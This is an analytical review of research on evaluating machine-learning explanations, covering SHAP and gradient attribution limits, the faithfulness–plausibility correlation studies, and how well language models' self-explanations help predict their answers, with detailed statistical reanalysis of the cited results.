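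Another task is to find spurious features, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, that should not affect the output. Someone who treats a nonzero score as evidence of local influence would raise a false alarm about model C. They would also miss a real influence if a model's output dips below its baseline value and then climbs back to it, because the score at that point is zero even though the output is rising.

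A third task is recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a better result. The test is whether the output is higher on average just above the feature's current value or just below it. Complete and linear scores can fail this test even on very simple models. If model A continues in a straight line below \$30,000, an applicant earning \$20,000 gets an output of 0 and a score of −0.2. Earning more would help this applicant, but someone might take the negative score as advice to earn less.

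Recourse is difficult for other attribution methods too. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no method can always point towards a helpful change and also vary continuously with the input. If the model's output has a valley, for example, applicants just left of the bottom should move left, and those just right of it should move right. Between them, the attribution must either jump from one direction to the other or pass through zero, where it gives no direction.

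*Prospector Heads* (2024) describes an attribution method designed to be neither complete nor linear, partly because of the impossibility theorem. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but this does not show that its scores are informative.

### Evaluating the model directly

Once the question is precise, a user with access to the model can answer it by running the model many times. For recourse, the user tries random values of a feature just above and just below its current value and compares the average outputs.

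Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true averages differ by 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,200 evaluations on each side are enough to get the direction right at least 95% of the time. A difference of 0.01 would take about 30,000 on each side. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that, once the task is defined, repeated evaluations can outperform more complex attribution methods. More evaluations bring the estimate closer to the true difference, while more computation for SHAP only brings the estimate closer to a score that may not measure that difference.

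Evaluating the model directly doesn't necessarily take more computation than calculating attribution scores. Exact SHAP values for a model with 20 features generally require an average output for each of about a million subsets of those features. But direct evaluation requires access to the model, which a rejected loan applicant rarely has.

### Is SHAP answering a different question?

Enouen and Liu (2025) reply in *InstaSHAP* that gradient-like tests of SHAP values, such as the theorem's, are ill-posed because a SHAP value measures how far a feature raises or lowers the output relative to the average, not how fast the output changes with the feature. In their example, $f = \cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$ with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1, the first feature has a SHAP value of zero at $x_1 = 1/4$ even though the function depends on $x_1$. Computing the SHAP value at other values of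 $x_1$ would reveal this dependence.

They also prove that SHAP values computed along changes to each feature can answer every question about a class of models if and only if the class has no feature interactions, meaning that one feature's effect never depends on another's. They say this doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores at a single input. To check whether SHAP can be trusted in practice, they suggest training a model without interactions on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original, SHAP is generally trustworthy there. On a task of classifying birds in photographs, they found a large gap in accuracy between the two models.

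Enouen and Liu are right about what the score measures, and the score is enough for a user who only wants the height. Their positive result is less useful for the tasks above. If the model has no interactions between features, changing one feature changes its SHAP value and the model's output by exactly the same amount. A user who can compute SHAP values at many inputs could therefore get the answer from the outputs alone.

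### Later proofs

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether an explanation gives any information about the model beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models we consider possible, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if this last step reduces the complexity of the set, measured by how well its models can fit random labels.

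By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP is usually thought to work best. The SHAP values at $x$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can avoid those points and still fit any finite sample. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, since a function can have any gradient at $x$ and change immediately away from $x$. The gradient's success above doesn't contradict this, because it depends on the model being nearly linear over the distance in question.

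SHAP becomes informative if we know a limit on the tree's depth, and gradients become informative if we know that they are bounded and change slowly. Every real tree has finite depth, so these results are partly about what the person receiving the explanation knows. A developer could help by disclosing such limits, or by guaranteeing that the explanation varies little among nearby inputs. Any reduction in complexity, however small, counts as "informative" here.

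Averaging scores over a dataset doesn't necessarily help. Scientists often drop features whose SHAP values are small on average, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. The data lie on a ring, but SHAP mixes feature values from different points and so also evaluates the model off the ring. The model's outputs there cancel the feature's effect in the SHAP calculation, so the average stays at zero even if more points from the ring are added.

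They fix this by shuffling each column of the dataset separately before computing SHAP, so that the average includes the unusual combinations. They prove that a small average score then justifies dropping the feature. They also point to earlier work that used off-data inputs to make an unfair algorithm look fair. An auditor therefore has reason to worry about worst cases even if they rarely arise by accident, because the developer may have chosen one deliberately.

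Other proofs concern different failures. Some saliency methods that modify backpropagation produce maps that hardly depend on a network's later layers. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes how SHAP, Integrated Gradients and other methods assign importance to variables unrelated to what the model predicts.

### What happens in trained models

The impossibility theorem shows that rich classes contain models with the same attribution scores but different behaviour. It doesn't show that the scores are an orthogonal proxy, which would require zero correlation across some population of models. If training rarely produced anything like model B, a positive score for an above-average income might usually go with a rising output.

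Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also tested trained networks. They used attribution scores to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions, then plotted the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as they varied the threshold for a "yes". A test no better than guessing gives a diagonal line, on which the true-positive and true-negative rates add up to 1. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to this line. The failure therefore occurs in trained networks as well as artificial functions, though tests on a few networks can't establish how common it is.

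A related problem does seem to be common. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. Training can use either of two features that carry almost the same information, so a different random seed can swap their ranks. The rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models brings such swaps below 1%, but leaves interchangeable features tied. The instability therefore behaves like noise, but the average describes a group of models rather than the single model that rejected the applicant.

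Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested SHAP scores for features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They extracted the features with a sparse autoencoder and trained a linear classifier to predict a film review's sentiment from them. They then compared each feature's averaged SHAP value with the effect of increasing that feature inside GPT-2, measured by how much the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across 116 features, the sizes of the scores and effects correlated at 0.26. For the direction of the effect, the correlation was −0.05, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.13.

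That near-zero result is weak evidence that SHAP is unrelated to direction, because the interval is wide and the scores were averaged across sentences. For a linear classifier, the averaged score is the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 evaluation sentences and in 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is largely random. The correlation could easily be near zero even if the weights predicted direction perfectly. The weights themselves (the classifier's slopes) had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

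Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging problem. Among features active in a sentence, the scores' correlation with direction averaged 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for a small neural classifier. These correlations are low, but the scores explain the classifier and the effects come from GPT-2, which may use the features differently.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that, for the neural classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them agreed with the measured effects. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that the standard axioms, including completeness and linearity, tend to produce similar attributions, which is a reason to expect such agreement. Agreement between two methods that share these axioms is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

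## Correlation studies of agreement with human-marked words

Overlap with human rationales is an easy way to score explanations because annotators mark the important words in each text only once, and developers can score any number of methods against those marks. ERASER uses overlap to measure plausibility, but a developer might hope that it also indicates faithfulness.

Whether overlap with human-marked words indicates a faithful explanation depends on the model. If the model uses roughly the words people mark, a faithful explanation will overlap well with them. If it relies only on an odd cue, such as an opening "a", a faithful explanation will have zero overlap. The correlation between overlap and faithfulness should therefore differ between models and be close to zero for a model that is guessing.

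### How ICE tests an explanation

Basu and Chakraborty measured this correlation with ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation). For each text, ICE keeps the 20% of words that an attribution method scores highest and measures how much of the model's prediction remains. It repeats this with 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%. This comparison is fairer than a raw deletion score because the random sets also leave odd fragments behind.

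In the film example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" have a win rate of 92% if they beat 46 of 50 random pairs when ICE deletes all other words. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as strong faithfulness. When ICE instead fills the gaps with other words (infill), the win rate falls to 44%, slightly below chance, in the paper's first version, where the fillers are "slow" and "familiar". The revised version uses different fillers and gives a win rate of 68%, labelled "weakly faithful", although the colour scale for the main results marks anything above 60% as faithful.

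ICE also calculates a p-value, which for the 92% win rate is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{random sets tried}} = \frac{1+4}{1+50} \approx 0.10$$

This is not significant at the usual 5% level. The phrase has five words and therefore only ten possible pairs, one of which is the rationale itself and can only tie with it. Even a rationale that was better than every other pair would win only about 90% of the time on average. Longer texts have far more possible sets of words, so this problem mostly affects short ones.

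Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention and gradients as the attribution methods. Switching from deletion to infill usually made little difference. On short texts, the median gap for attention was 1.7 percentage points. But on e-SNLI, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the win rate for gradients stayed at about 83%. A developer would therefore narrowly prefer attention under deletion but strongly prefer gradients under infill. On long film reviews, infill often gave the higher win rate. Attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages it.

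### A correlation close to zero

For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty correlated each explanation's win rate on e-SNLI with how much it overlapped the human rationale. The 90% intervals below are based on their sample sizes.

| Model | Method | Explanations | Correlation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Attention | 462 | 0.016 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | Gradient | 493 | −0.018 | −0.09 to 0.06 |
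| DeepSeek-7B | Attention | 370 | 0.033 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Gradient | 487 | 0.019 | −0.06 to 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention | 351 | 0.016 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | Gradient | 485 | 0.012 | −0.06 to 0.09 |

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, called these results strong evidence that faithfulness and plausibility are "orthogonal evaluation axes". The revision says only that the study detected no correlation and cannot exclude small ones, since about 400 explanations give 80% power to detect correlations of 0.14 or more. The revised description is better, though if anything slightly too cautious, because four of the six intervals exclude any observed correlation beyond ±0.1 and the other two come close.

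The true correlation could still be larger than the measured one, because measurement error can shrink correlations. Basu and Chakraborty do not report the reliability of individual explanations' win rates. The 50 random draws add little noise. If the true win rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, their reliability across repeated draws would be about 0.96. The test's other arbitrary choices may add much more noise.

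Prompt wording is one such choice. GPT-2's gradient win rate on e-SNLI ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. Another is the method of removing words. For the three models in the table, attention's average win rates under deletion and infill differ by only 2 to 4 points, so Llama 3.2's 44-point gap does not directly apply to them. But the correlation uses the scores for individual explanations, which can differ between the two methods even when the averages agree.

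The 95% interval for DeepSeek's attention extends up to about 0.135. Measurement noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to that value if both measures had reliabilities of 0.45, which is quite possible. Noise is a less likely explanation for all six results together. Their average is 0.01, and if they were independent, its 95% interval would extend up to about 0.05. Noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.3 to 0.05 only if both reliabilities were about 0.17. The six results are not fully independent, because they share models and probably many of the same texts. Even so, noise is probably not hiding a moderate relation that all three models share, though it could easily hide a weak one.

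GPT-2 adds little to this evidence. In the prompt tests it labelled 31% to 34% of e-SNLI examples correctly, and guessing among the three labels would give 33%. Human rationales mark the evidence for the right label, which a guessing model probably didn't use, so we should expect a correlation near zero.

Overlap also varies for reasons unrelated to plausibility. For a pair of sentences with 25 words, ICE's explanation has five words. The overlap can reach 1 if the annotator marked five words, but only 2/5, or 0.4, if the annotator marked two. Comparing each overlap with the overlap of random word sets, as ICE already does for the prediction, would remove much of this variation.

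### Explanations that do worse than random words

In 18 of 56 English configurations (combinations of a model, a dataset and an attribution method), the average win rate under deletion was below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these explanations anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. In one example, "tender, heartfelt drama", the gradient method picked "a" and lost to every random set.

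The count of 18 configurations below 50% makes the problem look more common than it is. If every method were only as good as chance, about half of the 56 configurations would fall below 50%. Nine of the 18 had win rates between 45% and 50%, and only two were below 40%, the paper's colour-scale threshold for anti-faithfulness. The clearest case is from the tests in other languages, where GPT-2's attention on French reviews won only 15.8% of the time (95% interval 11.2% to 20.4%). A method that loses this consistently is negatively related to what the model uses, rather than unrelated to it, and an evaluator could detect and perhaps exploit that relation.

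DeYoung and colleagues scored random orderings on ERASER and found attention worse than random on one measure. Basu and Chakraborty's claim that ERASER cannot detect such failures because it lacks random baselines is therefore too strong. ICE's advantage is that it tests each explanation separately and reports the uncertainty of the result.

In their tests on BERT, an older and smaller language model, LIME had a sufficiency score of 0.617 on short film reviews (higher is better in this version), but only 11.4% of its explanations were significantly better than random. On long reviews, gradients scored lower, at 0.519, yet 57.4% of their explanations were significantly better than random. Part of this difference arises because the test is weak on short texts. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency alone provides only relative information, which helps rank methods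 but doesn't define what counts as a "high" or "low" score.

### A positive relation across attribution methods

ICE's six correlations are across single explanations, so they do not show whether overlap can help a developer choose between methods. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, scored thirteen variants of eight attribution methods. To test faithfulness without deleting words, they gave a multilingual model an English sentence and its translation, matched up the words, and checked whether the attribution scores agreed. They measured plausibility by how well the scores picked out human-marked words in e-SNLI.

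They concluded that the best methods for plausibility and faithfulness are different, but the plausibility scores of those methods barely differ. The most faithful variant, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored 0.651 on plausibility, and the most plausible variants scored 0.653. Across all thirteen variants, plausibility correlates at 0.43 with agreement across translations (95% interval −0.15 to 0.80) and at 0.78 with comprehensiveness (0.40 to 0.93).

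Two of the variants use a layer's activations and ignore the model's output. Their scores agree well across translations but poorly with human marks, and excluding them raises the first correlation from 0.43 to 0.95. Agreement across translations is a questionable test of faithfulness because methods that ignore the output can do well on it. But excluding the two variants after seeing the results is also questionable, so 0.43 is the safer figure.

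The positive relation may have a simple cause. Gradient methods produce hundreds of numbers for each word, and averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel. Variants that discard the sign before combining the numbers mostly did better on both plausibility and faithfulness. Overlap might therefore be useful for detecting methods that lose information in this way, but not for ranking the good ones. Several variants also have nearly identical scores, so there are fewer than thirteen independent observations. Zaman and Belinkov also measured plausibility on a different model and dataset from the ones they used for faithfulness.

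*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) also reports that methods can do well on both faithfulness and plausibility. However, its standard for plausibility was a set of explanations written by GPT-4, so its results measure agreement with another model rather than with people.

### A reported trade-off across languages

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a relation in the opposite direction. The study gave two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The models labelled each text, copied out the words that served as evidence, and explained the label either in the language of the text or in English. The tasks were e-SNLI, fact verification and hate-speech detection, giving 24 combinations of task, language and model.

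Banerjee and colleagues found that asking for an English explanation barely changed accuracy but did change which words the models cited. They measured comprehensiveness as the share of predictions that flipped when they masked the cited words. Comprehensiveness fell in all 24 combinations, and Qwen's score on Hindi fact verification dropped from 0.579 to 0.101. Overlap with human rationales rose in 16 of the 24 combinations, including 12 of the 16 that did not involve hate speech. They call this a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness.

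The fall in comprehensiveness is convincing, but the rise in overlap is less so. If overlap were equally likely to rise or fall, 16 or more of 24 independent combinations would move in the same direction about 15% of the time. The two changes are also nearly uncorrelated across the 24 combinations (correlation 0.04, 95% interval about −0.37 to 0.44), so overlap did not tend to rise most where comprehensiveness fell most. The switch to English seems to lower comprehensiveness and often raise overlap, without a direct trade-off between the two.

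Individual examples show some sign of a trade-off on e-SNLI. Among Qwen's examples where overlap and comprehensiveness both changed clearly, comprehensiveness fell in about 85% of those where overlap rose and in 65% of those where overlap fell. Hate speech did not show this pattern, with figures of 82% and 85%. The English hate speech explanations often left out slurs that had driven the prediction, which lowered both scores.

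Sufficiency in this study is the share of predictions that stay the same when only the cited words remain, so higher is better. It rose in all 24 combinations. Banerjee and colleagues interpret high sufficiency with low comprehensiveness as a sign of rationalisation after the fact. But the text may instead contain redundant evidence, like "witty" in the film review, and the model may have used both the cited words and others. The two scores also add up to about 1 (between 0.84 and 1.06 in 50 of the 54 results), so they should not count as two independent signs of a loss of faithfulness.

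*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared how much attributions overlapped with human-marked words and how well a small circuit inside each model retained the model's behaviour. There was no clear relation across models. RoBERTa models had some of the best overlap but weak circuits, while several BERT models had the reverse. This pattern could come from differences between the two model families. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether plausible attributions are faithful, because it relates the plausibility of one kind of explanation to the quality of another.

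### Overlap as a test of the model

If an evaluator has good reason to trust an explanation, its overlap with human-marked regions can show whether the model is right for the right reasons. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan average this overlap for saliency maps over a dataset and report it next to accuracy.

One network was trained to recognise handwritten digits in images where the colour of a corner square revealed the digit, and another was trained on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98% accurate on test images with the revealing colours. But the most important pixel in the saliency map fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the second network and only 4.8% for the first. The first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1% when the colours were randomised, which confirmed that it had relied on the square.

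The same approach showed that one network classified people as smiling or not partly by their hair colour. The network was 93.6% accurate on test images with the same bias as its training data, but its most important pixel was never on the mouth. For a network trained on balanced data, the most important pixel was on the mouth in 26.3% of images.

Using overlap to grade the explanation of the first digit network would penalise it for correctly showing that the network ignored the digit. Low overlap may also be blamed on a poor model when the cause is a poor saliency method. Bang and colleagues found that scores for ImageNet classifiers ranged from 0 to 0.2 with one saliency method and from 0.1 to 0.6 with another. They recommend comparing models only with the same method. Even then, the scores were not comparable between two common types of network.

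Human annotators may also have more than one good reason in mind. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile classifier, each 92% or 93% accurate. One relied mainly on the mouth, another on the nose and the third on both. An evaluator who had marked only the mouth would have called the copy that relied on the nose misaligned, although a smile also changes other parts of the face.

Across 195 ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found no correlation between overlap and how well a model's features transferred to a new set of images when given one example per class. They suggest that the new images, which are small and usually show one object, may have been too simple for good reasoning to help.

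Some years earlier, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) had called overlap orthogonal to accuracy in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align*. They compared eight language models' attributions with people's explanations and found that overlap mostly had no significant correlation with accuracy. One measure correlated at 0.42, but only because the simplest model was poor at both. Without that model, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.04. That left seven models, and although each had several training runs, runs of the same model are not independent. With seven independent models, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.75 to 0.75.

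### How well human marks measure plausibility

Prasad and colleagues tried three ways to turn explanations that people had written in ordinary sentences into importance scores for words. The first marked every input word that also appeared in the explanation, the second used the attributions of a network given the explanation, and the third had three experts judge which words the writer had considered important. The scores from the three methods correlated with each other at only 0.11 to 0.24. For the model that agreed best with people, the correlation between its attributions and the human scores was 0.39 with the experts' marks but 0.21 with word matching. These figures are corrected for the agreement that arises with explanations of unrelated examples.

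The result can also depend on the formula used to measure overlap. In the hate speech results from *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), two scores for agreement with the same kind of human marks correlate at 0.01. A study that found no relation between faithfulness and one of these scores could still have found a relation with the other.

The words that annotators mark may not be the ones that determined their judgments. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examined 400 records of expert tutors grading essays. They built a model that reconstructs each grade from the tutor's explanation, then removed parts of the explanation. Removing the rubric ratings changed the reconstructed grades substantially, but removing the passages tutors cited as evidence changed them very little. The tutors may have found these passages afterwards to justify their grades. However,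 this experiment tests the reconstruction rather than the tutors' thinking, and a rubric rating could already contain whatever the tutor learned from the passage.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied automatic faithfulness metrics to human rationales from six datasets and found that both the rationales and the metrics can fail to work as intended. A low score for a human rationale could mean that people marked too little or that the model needed words that no person would consider evidence.

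Overlap is a proxy for how convincing people find an explanation. Banerjee and colleagues asked bilingual annotators to rate explanations on a five-point scale, without showing them the cited words, and found a rank correlation of 0.67 between the ratings and overlap. Even if overlap has no correlation with faithfulness, the ratings could still correlate with faithfulness anywhere between −0.74 and 0.74, since √(1 − 0.67²) is 0.74. ICE's near-zero result for overlap therefore leaves open whether convincing explanations are more faithful, and answering that requires people's ratings.

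## Correlation studies of how convincing an explanation is

People often give high ratings to language models' explanations of their own answers (self-explanations), but the most human-like explanation may not be the most faithful one (*The Probabilities Also Matter*, 2024). *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) collected people's ratings and checked whether the higher-rated explanations were better guides to what the model did. The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, but later studies still build on its design.

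### Predicting a model from its explanation

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though that answer is correct.

Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation of one of a model's answers lets a reader predict its answers to related inputs, called counterfactuals. Unlike faithfulness, it is easy to observe, because anyone with access to the model can check a prediction by giving it the related input. A faithful explanation can also have low counterfactual simulatability. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would not help a human reader predict anything.

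They score each explanation by its precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{related questions on which the reader predicted the model's answer}}{\text{related questions on which the explanation implied an answer}}$$

Chen and colleagues took most of their data from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer. The model answered each question and explained its answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then wrote related questions, ten per explanation, and three crowdworkers judged what answer the explanation implied for each one. The workers could use common sense, but had to follow the explanation wherever it applied. The researchers dropped the questions for which the explanation implied no answer, leaving 58.7%, or about six per explanation, and then asked the model the rest.

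In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that it isn't.

To check that precision can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the answer it had rejected. These forced explanations had a precision of 38.2%, compared with 83.4% for normal ones and 50% for random guessing. Precision averaged over many questions can therefore identify a group of very bad explanations, but this result doesn't show that six predictions are enough to rank several ordinary explanations of the same question.

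Normal explanations had an average precision of 77% to 84% on StrategyQA, depending on the model and on whether it wrote the explanation before or after its answer. People explaining their own answers averaged 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions.

### The near-zero correlation

Each of the two models wrote one explanation before answering and one after, so each question had four explanations. People rated the plausibility of all four. For each question, Chen and colleagues correlated these ratings with the four precision scores, then averaged the correlations over all the questions. The average was 0.012 with the Pearson coefficient and 0.021 with the Spearman coefficient. Plausibility ratings from different annotators correlated at 0.388 and 0.376.

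Chen and colleagues concluded in their 2023 preprint that noise in the ratings or in precision could not explain the weak correlation. In the version published in 2024, they kept the same four figures but made this claim only about the ratings.

Noise in the ratings isn't enough to reduce a substantial correlation to 0.012. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.388, then by the attenuation formula their correlation with a perfectly measured precision can be as high as √0.388, or 0.62, so the noise removes less than half of a real correlation.

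Precision is a different matter. If readers predict correctly 80% of the time, a score based on six predictions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Its reliability depends on how much the four explanations of a question really differ. If their true precisions have a variance of $V$ around an average of 0.8, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V}{V + (0.16 - V)/6}$$

A correlation across four explanations is also extremely imprecise. If the true correlation is zero and the data are normally distributed, every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Averaging over many questions fixes this, but the average is still about 15% too small because each correlation uses only four points. The table combines these effects, assuming one plausibility rating per explanation. The last column gives the number of questions needed for a 90% interval around 0.012 to exclude a true correlation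 of 0.3.

| Standard deviation of true precision among the four explanations | Reliability of precision | Expected average if the true correlation is 0.3 | 0.012 after correction | Questions needed to rule out 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 740 |
| 10 points | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 170 |
| 20 points | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 65 |

The correlation is small in every row even after the correction for noise, so Chen and colleagues' estimate is still not evidence of a useful relation. Their data would rule out such a relation if the study used a few hundred questions, unless the four explanations barely differ in precision, in which case it hardly matters which one a reader gets. These calculations are somewhat optimistic because they leave out disagreement between the people making the predictions, who agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.504, where 1 is perfect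 agreement and 0 is chance).

Picking explanations by plausibility would also have little practical benefit. If true precision has a standard deviation of 10 points, always picking the most plausible of the four explanations would raise precision by about a quarter of a percentage point at the estimated correlation. If the true correlation were 0.3, the gain would still be only about two points.

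The result might be different for a wider mix of explanations. All four came from fairly good models that were trying to explain their own answers. The forced explanations argued for wrong answers, so readers would presumably have found many of them implausible, and including them could have produced a clear positive correlation. Plausibility ratings could therefore still help a developer screen out terrible explanations.

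The correlation also depends on how plausibility is defined. Chen and colleagues define it by factual correctness and logical coherence. One of their example explanations is that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks because omnivores can. Annotators should rate this as implausible, but if the model also answers that pigs can use chopsticks, the explanation is precise. The BLT explanation is the opposite, plausible but imprecise. A model that consistently applies false beliefs will produce many explanations like the chopsticks one, and these lower the correlation. Someone deciding whether to believe the answer should still care that the explanation is false.

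### Carrying information and carrying more of it

Explanations could help readers predict a model's answers even if the more convincing ones don't help more. In these invented cases, a reader predicts the answers with no explanation, with one from the less convincing half, or with one from the more convincing half.

| Case | No explanation | Less convincing half | More convincing half |
|---|---|---|---|
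| Explanations help, and convincingness doesn't matter | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Explanations help, and convincing ones help more | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Explanations don't help on average, but convincing ones do | 70% | 65% | 75% |

Convincingness is unrelated to helpfulness only in the first case, even though explanations help equally on average in both. Chen and colleagues' correlation compares the last two columns. Their precision scores don't include the column without explanations, so a precision of 80% could partly reflect how predictable the model already was. For example, a reader who knows that a model said yes about eagles might guess yes about penguins without seeing any explanation.

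Most of the later research measures what explanations add on average, which leaves the comparison between more and less convincing ones untested.

### How much newer models' explanations add

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models from 2025 with a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG). Another language model, the predictor, sees a question, the tested model's answer and a related question, and predicts the answer to the related question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Then

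$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or 35%. An NSG of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative NSG means they misled the predictors.

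Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas. For related questions, they used real records that differed from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, rather than having a model invent them. They had 7,000 pairs and averaged the results over five predictors. They also counted highly misleading explanations, meaning those after which all five predictors were wrong.

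| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
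| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The other eight models had NSGs between 15.8% and 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest, so size seems to stop mattering fairly early. A model that sometimes gives different answers to the same question can't score 100%. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always chose the most likely answer would reach 77.8%.

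These averages combine topics with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to do nothing, on the principle of not taking active measures. The principle sounds reasonable, so a reader would expect the model to follow it again, but GPT-5.2 swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders.

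The study gives strong evidence that self-explanations carry information, at least for other language models, but it is less clear how much of that information comes from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The substitutes delivered between 88% and 95% of the original gain across families. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with substitutes. Self-explanations did better in all five families, so models do seem to have some special knowledge of themselves. But another model could provide most of the benefit after seeing only the question and the answer.

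Part of this benefit may come from correcting the predictors' own tendency to expect change. Without an explanation, they often predicted that an answer would change when it stayed the same. With explanations, the rate of this mistake fell from 38.8% to 20.4% for one predictor and from 17.2% to 11.8% for another. A sensible explanation from any source might reduce this mistake.

Mayne and colleagues did not collect ratings of how convincing the explanations were, so their NSG results don't directly show whether convincing explanations carry more information. Their closest evidence is a preliminary finding that explanations helped more when the model had stated higher confidence in its answer, but a model's stated confidence is not the same as a reader's impression of its explanation. Collecting ratings for a sample of the 7,000 pairs would allow a direct test, with the baseline that Chen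 and colleagues lacked.

### Human readers and longer outputs

Explanations may help people less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, returned to StrategyQA and compared ways of writing the related questions. Language models generated three sets of questions. Four other sets used controlled changes based on pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, such as replacing "Do all birds fly?" with "Do some birds fly?" or adding a relevant fact to the question.

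When language models made the predictions, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the models guessing more often. They could abstain for lack of information, and without explanations the weaker model's accuracy was as low as 40.5% on one set, which is below chance for yes/no questions.

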